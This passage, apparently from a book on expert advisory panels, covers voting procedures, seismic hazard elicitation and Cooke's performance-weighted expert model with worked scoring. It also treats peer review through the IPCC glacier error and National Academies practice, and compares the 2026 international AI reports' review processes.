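According to the FDA, members of its advisory committees often used to vote aloud, one after another. Susan Wood, a former FDA official, said in 2007 that each member commented and voted knowing the earlier votes. In August 2008 the agency advised its committees to vote simultaneously, by raising hands, holding up cards or writing ballots.

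The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives reasons for having members vote simultaneously. Research suggests that when members vote one after another, early votes can influence later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. FDA committees often vote in front of a passionate audience, which may add to the pressure. A remark made during the vote could also change how members understand the question, so that later voters answer a different question from earlier ones.

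Simultaneous voting makes it harder for members to defer to colleagues who know more. A cardiologist who knew little about livers could once wait for the liver specialist's vote and follow it, which may well have been sensible. Now she has to find out what the specialist thinks before the vote. The FDA therefore asks the chair to draw out all members' views first, including those of non-voting members. It considers secret ballots generally inappropriate because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion. Soon after the vote, someone reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their votes.

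The count still leaves out members' expertise, how certain they were, and any conditions they attached. Suppose a committee votes nine to three for a heart drug whose main danger is to the liver, and the liver specialist votes against it. Her vote may be the most informative, but newspapers will report only the totals. A yes vote also counts the same whether the member was certain, barely persuaded, or in favour only if doctors test every patient's liver each month.

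Separate votes on each part of the question would show more than a single vote on the whole, but the results can contradict each other. Suppose three members agree that a drug deserves approval only if it is both effective and safe. Anna thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is effective but unsafe, and Carla thinks it is safe but ineffective. Two of the three consider the drug effective and two consider it safe, but two oppose approval. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and any panel that divides a hybrid question into parts can run into it. The panel has to decide in advance whether its advice will follow the votes on the parts or the vote on the whole.

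### Proponents and evaluators

A nuclear plant has to withstand the shaking that might plausibly occur at its site. In most of the United States, strong earthquakes are too rare for records alone to show how severe that shaking could be. Analysts therefore estimate the chance of shaking above various levels, using experts' judgements about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance.

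In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each ran a large study of this kind for plants in the central and eastern states. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later noted that experts within each study had differed significantly, as had the two studies' average results. The disagreement had practical consequences because engineers need to know how strong to build a plant.

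An average can also depend almost entirely on one person's estimate, whether that person has better evidence or just a favourite model. If four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at one in 100,000, a fifth who puts it at one in 1,000 raises the average to about one in 4,800.

In the mid-1990s the NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, seven specialists under Robert Budnitz, to recommend how future studies should use experts. Its members concluded that studies commonly disagreed because analysts had run them differently, rather than for technical reasons. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, separate the roles an expert can play:

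- A resource expert presents data or a method that she knows well, without arguing for a conclusion.
- A proponent argues for a particular model or interpretation, which is often her own.
- An evaluator hears the proponents, questions them and judges how credible each model is.

A scientist can take different roles at different times, but everyone should know which role she is in. An evaluator who has published a model has to judge it as critically as competing models. Evaluators also try to describe the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold after seeing all the evidence, rather than only their own opinions.

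The procedure has four levels of increasing complexity and cost. At the lowest level, a small team reads the literature and does the evaluation itself. At the highest, a facilitator leads a panel of evaluators through workshops where proponents challenge one another. By the end, the evaluators have all considered the same evidence, so giving them equal weight is easier to defend than at the start.

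Assigning members roles as proponents or evaluators partly solves a problem Ballantyne left open, how to distinguish a specialist's evidence from her faction's interpretation of it. The chair can ask the specialist to speak as a proponent and invite someone from the other faction to do the same. On the AI release panel, the two alignment researchers who disagree would be proponents when they discuss their own work, and the other members would evaluate their arguments. The evaluators would need what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise to follow these arguments.

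In a 1997 review, the National Research Council credited the committee with substantial contributions and said its central theme was how to elicit and combine expert opinion. But the procedure can accurately capture what informed specialists think and still produce a wrong answer, because it has no step that tests their judgements against reality. An evaluator following these rules in 2017 might have reached the same view of general AI as JASON did.

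### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed such a test with two colleagues in 1988. In the method, which he calls the classical model, the organisers ask experts two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the panel wants answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. The organisers score each expert on the calibration questions and use the scores to weight the experts' answers to the target questions.

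Good calibration questions are hard to find. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict performance in their own field. Organisers instead look for unpublished data, forthcoming reports or unusual breakdowns of existing figures. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of foodborne illness. The organisers told 48 experts that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and asked how many contained salmonella (the answer was 200).

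For each question an expert gives three numbers, her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below the first number, an even chance that it lies below the second, and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If she judges her uncertainty well, the true values should fall into those bins with probabilities

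p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N questions, the organisers count how many true values fell into each bin and divide by N, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). They measure the gap between the observed and expected shares with a quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

A bin with no answers contributes zero. The total is zero if the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they move apart. Even an expert who judges her uncertainty well will miss the expected shares somewhat by luck. If the questions are independent, statisticians know roughly how large such misses tend to be, because 2N · I(s, p) then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines the accuracy score as the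 probability of a miss at least as large as the expert's. If F is the distribution function,

accuracy = 1 − F(2N · I(s, p)).

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The table shows where the true values fell.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th percentile | 2N · I(s, p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
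| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For Expert A, the two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139, and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. Their sum is about 0.044, and multiplying it by 2N, or 20, gives 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 83 percent of the time, so A's answers give no reason to doubt her calibration. With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because a perfect score would require fractional numbers of answers in the bins.

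Six of the ten true values fell outside the ranges Expert B had been 90 percent sure of. Her outer bins therefore contribute 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.075, and her inner bins contribute 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.324. The sum is 0.751, which multiplied by 20 gives 15.0. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

A's score doesn't mean that she is 83 percent likely to be well calibrated. Reading it that way would repeat the acoustics teams' mistake with the Kennedy recording.

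### Information, the cut-off and the weight

An expert can get a respectable accuracy score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If all ten true values fall inside her ranges, five on each side of her medians, she scores 0.55 however wide the ranges are. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges.

The organisers first choose a background range for each question, usually just wide enough to contain every expert's numbers and the true value if they know it, plus a margin of 10 percent at each end. They then compare the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly across this range. If her four bins cover fractions r₁ to r₄ of it, her information on that question is

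p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and her score is the average over all the questions. Suppose the background runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has added nothing to the even spread and scores zero. Answers of 25, 50 and 75 score 0.37, and answers of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76. For quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the organisers do the same on a logarithmic scale.

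An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score multiplied by her information score, but is zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 excludes Expert B, though she would have little influence even without it. If A's information score were 0.37 and B's 1.76, A's product would be about 0.30 and B's about 0.003, which would leave B with 1 percent of the weight. Accuracy scores vary so much more than information scores that an expert can't make up for low accuracy by sounding precise.

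Cooke includes a cut-off so that, over a long series of questions, experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. In practice, organisers choose the cut-off by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

Finally, the organisers take a weighted average of the experts' full probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if two equally weighted experts give 90 percent ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability within the two original ranges.

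A common variation calculates a separate weight for each question, using the expert's information score on that question alone. A member who knows little about one part of a hybrid question can then reduce her influence by giving a wide range. This works well only if she realises that the question is outside her expertise, and Linus Pauling, for example, would presumably have given a narrow range for vitamin C.

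### How well do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which 322 established experts answered between seven and 17 calibration questions each. Only 87 had accuracy scores above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert reached 0.05. A panel that relies on its members' credentials will therefore often include people whose stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

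Some experts really are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether chance could explain the differences in performance, using 49 studies with about 530 experts. For each study, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 percent of its scrambled versions in two or three of the studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that chance could still explain the differences in about one study in five.

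Weighting the experts doesn't necessarily give better answers than treating them equally. Ideally, researchers would check this against the true answers to the target questions, but these rarely become known. Researchers later observed them in only two of the 45 studies Cooke and a colleague had collected by 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used the calibration questions instead. They calculated the weights from 80 percent of the questions, tested the combined forecast on the remaining 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split.

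Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about once in a thousand tries. In the larger set of 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights won these comparisons on the product of accuracy and information, because their ranges were much narrower. On accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better on the questions held back for testing, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Narrower ranges are often worth this loss of accuracy, since a range too wide to guide a decision is useless. But a safety panel may reasonably prefer the wider ranges if being surprised by a disaster would do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

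Other researchers have found weaker support for performance weights. In the first test of this kind, Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights performed better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage with 28 studies, but none when they later used 40.

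Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his coin example, one expert gives an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50 percent. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, and the combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The test always shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the missing answer. This criticism is fair, but a method that changes so much when one answer is removed may also be relying on too few answers.

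Ten questions are enough to reveal Expert B's overconfidence, but they are much less reliable at detecting milder cases. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time will typically miss three out of ten. If her answers fall 2, 3, 4, 1 across the bins, she scores 0.31 and easily passes the cut-off.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of the ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. There are 560 ways to leave out three of the questions, and each produces its own set of weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and his co-authors accept that such tests support the general method, not any particular set of weights.

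Colson and Cooke's main example is a study of invasive species that ships had brought to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about figures that government agencies had yet to publish, on matters such as fish catches and angling. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about a billionth, and the expert who gave the narrowest ranges was the least accurate. The organisers gave all the weight to two experts, about 65 percent to one and 35 percent to the other. On the calibration questions, this combination scored 0.93 for accuracy, against 0.04 for equal weights.

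But the organisers had chosen the weights using those same questions. When Colson and Cooke held some questions back, the advantage in the combined score fell to about 2 percent. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every size of test.

In nearly half of the 33 studies, performance weights that stayed the same for every question gave all the weight to one expert. Colson and Cooke point out that this often means only that adding the other experts would not improve the score. Still, an advisory body that convened a dozen people would have trouble explaining why it published only one person's opinion. Most of these evaluations also come from Cooke, who invented the method, and his collaborators, though they have published their data, which lets others check the results.

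A panel that can't write good calibration questions may still be able to improve its estimates. In their 2020 paper, Cooke and his co-authors compared ways to produce a single best estimate for 570 quantities. The usual method, averaging the experts' medians, produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their full distributions, which doesn't require testing anyone.

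### Can members tell who the best expert is?

A panel could avoid this work if its members already knew whose judgement to trust. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether people know this. They ran six workshops with 123 people, from novices to specialists with decades of experience, in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants introduced themselves, rated their own and one another's expertise from 0 to 10, and then answered five to ten factual questions. After seeing and discussing everyone's answers, they privately answered again.

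Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and ratings by others correlated at 0.85, even though in some workshops most participants had just met. The ratings generally rose with years of experience and, less consistently, with publications and qualifications. But they did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion. The highest-status participant often did worse than the group's average after discussion.

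Status may still be weakly related to accuracy. In five of the six workshops, higher-status people were slightly more accurate in the second round, and groups of 13 to 25 people with at most ten questions are too small to rule out a modest relationship. The questions also came from the participants' own broad fields, so the study didn't test whether a virologist is better than a lawyer at judging questions about viruses. It does suggest that a chair can't find the best judge among several qualified scientists by looking at their CVs or asking their colleagues.

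The discussion helped more than the ratings did, and average accuracy improved substantially in all six workshops. The order was probably important, because everyone committed to an answer before hearing the others and then gave a final answer in private. An FDA committee takes only the second of these steps, since its members discuss the question before they vote. Asking them to write down a provisional view first would take a few minutes.

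### Eliciting estimates of AI risk

Regulators now want numbers for AI risks too. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what these methods are. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the risk of each, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for such a list. The workshop's organisers also say that well-calibrated estimates from experts are hard to get.

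The largest recent attempt is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading the others' reasons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They put the chance for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4).

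That interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close the average is to the truth. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible like democratic norms, so one expert may have pictured a pandemic and another an expensive cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is more useful for seeing which risks worry experts most than for deciding whether a particular risk is 10 or 20 percent.

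*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts narrower questions. It breaks a scenario into parts, and the experts estimate how much a language model with certain abilities would change each one. They estimate alone, discuss the results and estimate again, much as in Burgman's workshops. The organisers train them with simple calibration exercises, and people with a strong forecasting record question their reasoning. These steps should reduce overconfidence, but they don't give more weight to experts who score better.

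*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, than about probabilities. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the organisers' baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult a task the AI system could perform. An organiser can catch slips like these by talking to the experts, which is one reason Cooke and his co-authors discourage mailing questionnaires to large numbers of people.

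The cybersecurity researchers had no true answers to compare the experts' estimates with, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. This check could identify someone who is carelessly confident in an unusual view, but it would also count against an expert whose confident, unusual view was correct.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human experts with a panel simulated by language models. The panel's estimates were accurate and well calibrated on three benchmarks, and it reproduced three earlier studies of human experts. It costs little to run and can update its estimates as new evidence arrives. But a panel that matches human experts is only as good as those experts were, and several copies of a language model probably share more blind spots than several people do. If nobody has measured a risk, the simulated panel's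 estimates can't be checked against data, which is also true of a human panel's.

Calibration questions for AI catastrophes are hard to find because no such catastrophe has happened. Colson and Cooke think expert judgement works best for quantities that someone could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to people. They add that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The chance that an AI system will help cause a pandemic depends partly on measurable things, like whether beginners can follow its instructions, and partly on how many people will want to cause one.

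An AI safety board could at least test its members on the measurable part. Before an experiment with beginners, each member could give her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the share who will complete each laboratory step. She could do the same for how long outside testers will take to get around a new safeguard, or for a forthcoming model's score on an unpublished test. AI companies produce results like these every few months, so a board could collect ten fairly independent questions much faster than earthquake researchers can.

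A member with Expert B's results should then lose influence over similar questions. A member with Expert A's results would have earned some trust on experiments and safeguards, but not necessarily on terrorists' intentions, which the test did not cover. For that part of the estimate, the board would do better to publish each member's range and reasons than to calculate a weighted average.

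## Checking a panel's report: borrowed chapters, outside review and dissent

Some of a panel's draft report usually comes from other people's work. The BSE working party, for example, took its account of the epidemic from others without checking it. Some borrowing is unavoidable, since a dozen people can't do all the research behind a hybrid question, but it means that a report can contain passages no member is able to check. The usual remedy is to send the draft to outside specialists before publication, as the US National Academies do for every report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this on a much larger scale, but in 2007 it still published a claim about glaciers that a specialist would have rejected at once.

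### How the National Academies review a report

The review begins when every member of the study committee is satisfied with the draft. The Academies recruit reviewers, who must be independent of that committee, and look for a range of views as well as expertise. A Report Review Committee, currently 16 members of the three academies, oversees the process. According to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a study by an organisation of national science academies, the Report Review Committee reports directly to the governing board, and its staff come from outside the units that run the studies. The people who managed a study therefore don't control its review.

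The National Academies give each outside reviewer the whole draft, the statement of task and written instructions. The Academies ask whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the draft answers the whole question, but not whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusions. Reviewers also check that the committee has stayed within its task and expertise, and that it says where a conclusion rests mainly on value judgements or the members' collective opinion.

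The committee receives the comments without the reviewers' names. It must answer them in a detailed "response to review" but need not agree with them, according to an Academies guide reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016). By 2010 the people overseeing a review had also begun to summarize the most significant issues. The committee had to respond in writing to those and to any other substantive comment it rejected.

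One or two outside experts, called monitors, then judge whether the revised draft deals adequately with the comments. A monitor can suggest further changes or recommend sign-off, but the National Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. Every committee member must also approve the revised draft. After that, only minor editorial details may change.

The monitor is the most valuable part of this procedure. A committee that has argued over a paragraph for months may think it has answered an objection when it has only repeated itself, and the monitor can reject the answer. But the monitor may not be a specialist in the disputed point either. There may also be too few reviewers to give every subject a specialist reader. One National Research Council report lists five.

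The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but keep their comments permanently confidential. The list comes with a warning that the reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft. Readers therefore can't tell from the list which reviewers admired the report and which thought it badly mistaken.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC wrote that if warming continued at the current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". It contradicted this in the next sentence, predicting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The glaciers actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of the area it predicted would remain.

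Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced both sentences to an Indian environmental magazine, *Down to Earth*. In a 1996 paper, the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov had predicted that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the magazine printed this as a forecast for 2035 in an article about the Himalaya. It also cited a study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain for the claim that the glaciers would disappear. The study was never published and contains nothing resembling the quotation.

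The IPCC paragraph uses wording from the magazine *Down to Earth* almost unchanged but cites a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. The table beside the paragraph shows that the WWF report was not the real source. *Down to Earth* gave the Pindari glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year, because somebody divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The IPCC's table repeats this mistake, while the WWF report gives the correct figure of 23 metres. Yale Climate Connections speculates that one author pasted in the magazine's text as a working note. A reviewer later asked for more references, and another author may have added the WWF report because it covered the same subject.

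The paragraph was in the Asia chapter of the volume on the impacts of climate change. The chapter's four coordinating lead authors, from the Philippines, Japan, India and China, included a forestry scientist and a climate modeller but no glaciologist. The chapter lists its authors together, so readers can't tell who wrote the paragraph. The Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser said that the authors "might have been good hydrologists or botanists" but knew no glaciology (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). He estimated that losing the glaciers by 2035 would take at least 12 degrees of warming.

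Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none of them criticised the claim. Several reviewers of the second draft came close to catching it:

- David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, saw the contradiction. "100,000? You just said it will disappear," he wrote. The authors noted that they had failed to clarify this, and then left both sentences as they were.
- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed out that some glaciers in the western Himalaya might be growing, and named papers that supported this. The authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version. They cited none of them.
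- The Japanese government twice questioned how likely the melting was. The authors inserted the word "likely" into the second sentence and kept "very high" in the first.
- The Indian government objected to a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary for policymakers and wanted a reference or a deletion. The authors cut the passage from the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

In eight cases the authors replied that they had revised the section, but in five of those, according to Yale Climate Connections, the final text was unchanged.

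The IPCC did have glacier specialists, but they were mostly working on another volume. Kaser was a lead author of the first volume, on the physical science, which included a detailed section on the world's glaciers. He told Hood that glaciologists found that volume much more attractive and failed to pick up the mistake in the second. He also said he had warned colleagues late in 2006, months before publication. The procedure did not require anyone writing the Asia chapter to show the paragraph to the glaciologists on the first volume, who knew the answer.

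The reviewers' comments should have been enough to stop the claim, though better reviewers would have helped. Saltz didn't need any glaciology to see that a glacier can't both disappear and keep a fifth of its area, and the authors only had to look up their own source. They were also handling about 1,550 comments on the Asia chapter, and the whole volume received about 37,000. Each chapter had Review Editors to make sure that the authors dealt with comments properly, but the authors had the final say. A monitor with the power to withhold approval could have insisted on an answer to Saltz. The monitor would have had to compare the authors' replies with the new text, because a reply such as "Appropriate revisions and edits made" sounds adequate on its own.

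### The 2010 review of the climate panel

After the error became public in early 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures. The council appointed 12 experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton. They could reconstruct what had gone wrong because the IPCC had kept every comment and reply. They blamed the authors for not considering thoughtful comments, and the Review Editors for allowing this.

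Shapiro's committee recommended that Review Editors use their full authority and begin by summarising the most significant issues. Authors would answer these issues in detail, give short answers to other substantive comments and ignore editorial ones. The committee also said the IPCC should decide which kinds of unpublished source were unacceptable and flag the rest. It wanted lead authors to document that they had considered the range of scientific views, including those they left out.

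The committee had found a related problem in how the second volume expressed confidence. Its authors assigned "high confidence" to the statement that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed farming "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The statement rested on little published evidence, and the words "up to" made it almost impossible to refute. The committee wanted authors to state how much evidence they had and how much experts agreed, and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes.

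Shapiro's committee also observed that the review was not truly independent, because the scientists in charge of each volume chose its Review Editors. It offered the Academies' Report Review Committee as a model. That choice is no surprise, since four of Shapiro's seven staff came from the Academies' National Research Council, but the point is a good one. Shapiro's committee made no formal recommendation because it wasn't clear who had both the standing and the capacity to review something so large.

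The IPCC adopted many of the proposals in 2010 and 2011. It gave all its working groups common guidance on uncertainty, strengthened the guidance for Review Editors, and introduced a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. It ruled out blogs as sources, and generally newspapers and magazines too, which would have covered *Down to Earth*. Its management changed less than the proposals had called for. Shapiro's committee had wanted an executive committee with three independent members, but the IPCC created one made up of its own officers. It kept its secretary instead of electing an executive director, and the leaders of each working group continued to choose the Review Editors.

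The IPCC also kept publishing its reviews. *SROCC First Order Draft Expert Review Comments* (2019), from its report on the oceans and ice, has 140 pages on the chapter on high mountains, with reviewers' names beside their comments and the authors' replies. Anyone can now compare a reply with the final text, as Shapiro's committee did with the glaciers. The Academies keep comments confidential so that reviewers will speak freely, which is a reasonable concern when a junior scientist is criticising people who may assess her next grant. Publishing the comments without names would give readers most of the benefit, though in a small field people might guess who wrote what.

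### *Changing Climate* and its summary

Even if every chapter is sound, the summary can give a different impression of the evidence. A Dutch government agency found that the summary of the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts emphasized the negative effects of warming more than the chapters did. *Changing Climate*, a 1983 report from the National Academies, drew the opposite accusation, that its summary emphasized the negative effects less than its chapters did.

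Congress had asked for a study of rising carbon dioxide, and the Academies gave the job to a committee of nine under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Members and a few colleagues wrote chapters under their own names. The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky covered the effects on climate, and the oceanographer Roger Revelle covered sea level. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe projected emissions, while Thomas Schelling, another economist, considered the consequences for welfare and policy. The whole committee put its name to an opening summary and synthesis, in which it advised caution rather than panic, called for more research and did not support an immediate move away from fossil fuels.

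In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argue that this opening departed from the scientific chapters. The natural scientists had largely agreed with earlier assessments that serious warming was coming, but the opening followed the economists, who stressed how uncertain the distant future was and how well people might adapt to it. The historians hold Nierenberg responsible and think he played down his colleagues' concerns for political reasons.

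Nicolas Nierenberg, Walter Tschinkel and Victoria Tschinkel replied in the same journal with *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010). They describe how the committee's members worked for several years, dividing the subjects by expertise and then agreeing on the synthesis as a joint statement. They also argue that other assessments at the time expressed deep concern without recommending major policy changes. Two of the three are William Nierenberg's children, so they had a personal reason to defend him, although that doesn't make their account wrong.

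Their best evidence is that nobody dissented. Revelle and another member, the ecologist George Woodwell, had helped write a 1979 report to the White House's environmental advisers that urged early action on carbon dioxide. Both would probably have noticed a whitewash. But members sign summaries for many reasons, including fatigue, and a signature doesn't show who shaped the text. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway say that the physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote a scathing critique when he reviewed the report. The report's conclusions survived, and because the Academies keep reviews confidential, readers in 1983 had no way to learn that he had objected.

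The two sides may be arguing about a question the scientific chapters couldn't settle. Smagorinsky could estimate how much the planet would warm, but his chapter could not show whether preventing this was worth the cost of burning less coal, which depends on economics and on how much people today should give up for their descendants. No one specialises in synthesising the answer to a hybrid question, so those writing the synthesis have to take special care to say where the evidence ends and their judgement begins. The Academies' current review criteria include this distinction, and a sentence drawing it in 1983 might have prevented much of the quarrel.

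### Minority statements and signed chapters

A member who can't accept the majority's conclusion can write a minority statement, which the panel prints with its report. The Academies printed one as an appendix to a 2002 report on fuel-economy standards for cars. Most of the committee concluded that the move to smaller and lighter vehicles had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. David Greene, a transport researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, dissented because they thought the evidence was too uncertain to support such a conclusion.

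Readers of that report learn which claim was disputed, by whom and why, and can look up the members' backgrounds. Greene and Keller were not mainly road safety researchers, while the majority included one from an institute funded by car insurers. These backgrounds don't settle the dispute, because the dissenters' objection was mostly about statistics, which a transport researcher can judge. But the published dissent is far more useful than a unanimous paragraph in which the majority has softened its estimate to get two reluctant colleagues to agree.

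A stubborn member gains bargaining power by threatening to write a minority statement, and a lobby that dislikes the report will quote the dissent as though it carried the same weight as the rest. Panels can limit these problems by asking dissenters to name the specific conclusion they reject and give their evidence.

Signed chapters help with a different problem, because they show whose knowledge was used in a passage that everyone accepts. If John Wilesmith's name had been on the epidemiology in the BSE report, readers would have known that it came from the ministry's own laboratory. Historians could compare the summary of *Changing Climate* with its chapters partly because they knew who had written each one. But an author's name doesn't show that anyone else has checked the chapter, so it would be better to print the name of an outside specialist who has, along with any objection she still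 holds.

### Two reports on AI

Two international panels published broad assessments of AI in 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, and the UN's scientific panel on AI released its first report in July. The table compares how the two panels checked their drafts.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel's first report |
|---|---|---|
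| Outside readers before publication | Subject specialists for early drafts; then nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, senior advisers, 18 industry organisations and 30 civil-society groups | None mentioned |
| Who decides what to change | The writing team, with the chair having the last word | The panel's 40 members |
| How disagreement can appear | Government nominees can have differing views noted in a footnote or appendix | A general disclaimer that no member need endorse every point |
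| Who answers for the text | The chair | The whole panel |

The Safety Report was much better reviewed. Bengio and colleagues also thank about 70 informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who studies misinformation. They could catch mistakes in their own subjects that a machine-learning researcher would miss, just as Kaser could have caught mistakes in the Asia chapter.

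But the review is closer to the IPCC's procedure before 2010 than to the Academies'. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", and no outside monitor checks whether they have. The rules also don't require the comments and replies to be published. This matters because the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct errors about their own systems, but they also gain if a passage about their systems' risks becomes milder, and readers can't see what changes they asked for. Some of the civil-society reviewers were not fully independent of the writers, since at least five of the 30 groups, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were also listed affiliations of people on the writing team.

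The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first edition, including the provision for dissent. A notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, repeats that the report can record dissenting views. The rules give this option to members nominated by governments and international organisations, but not to the writers, who may know more about the disputed point. The report names three chapter leads without saying which chapters they led, so a reader can't tell who vouches for the pages on biological weapons. According to its disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or the chair.

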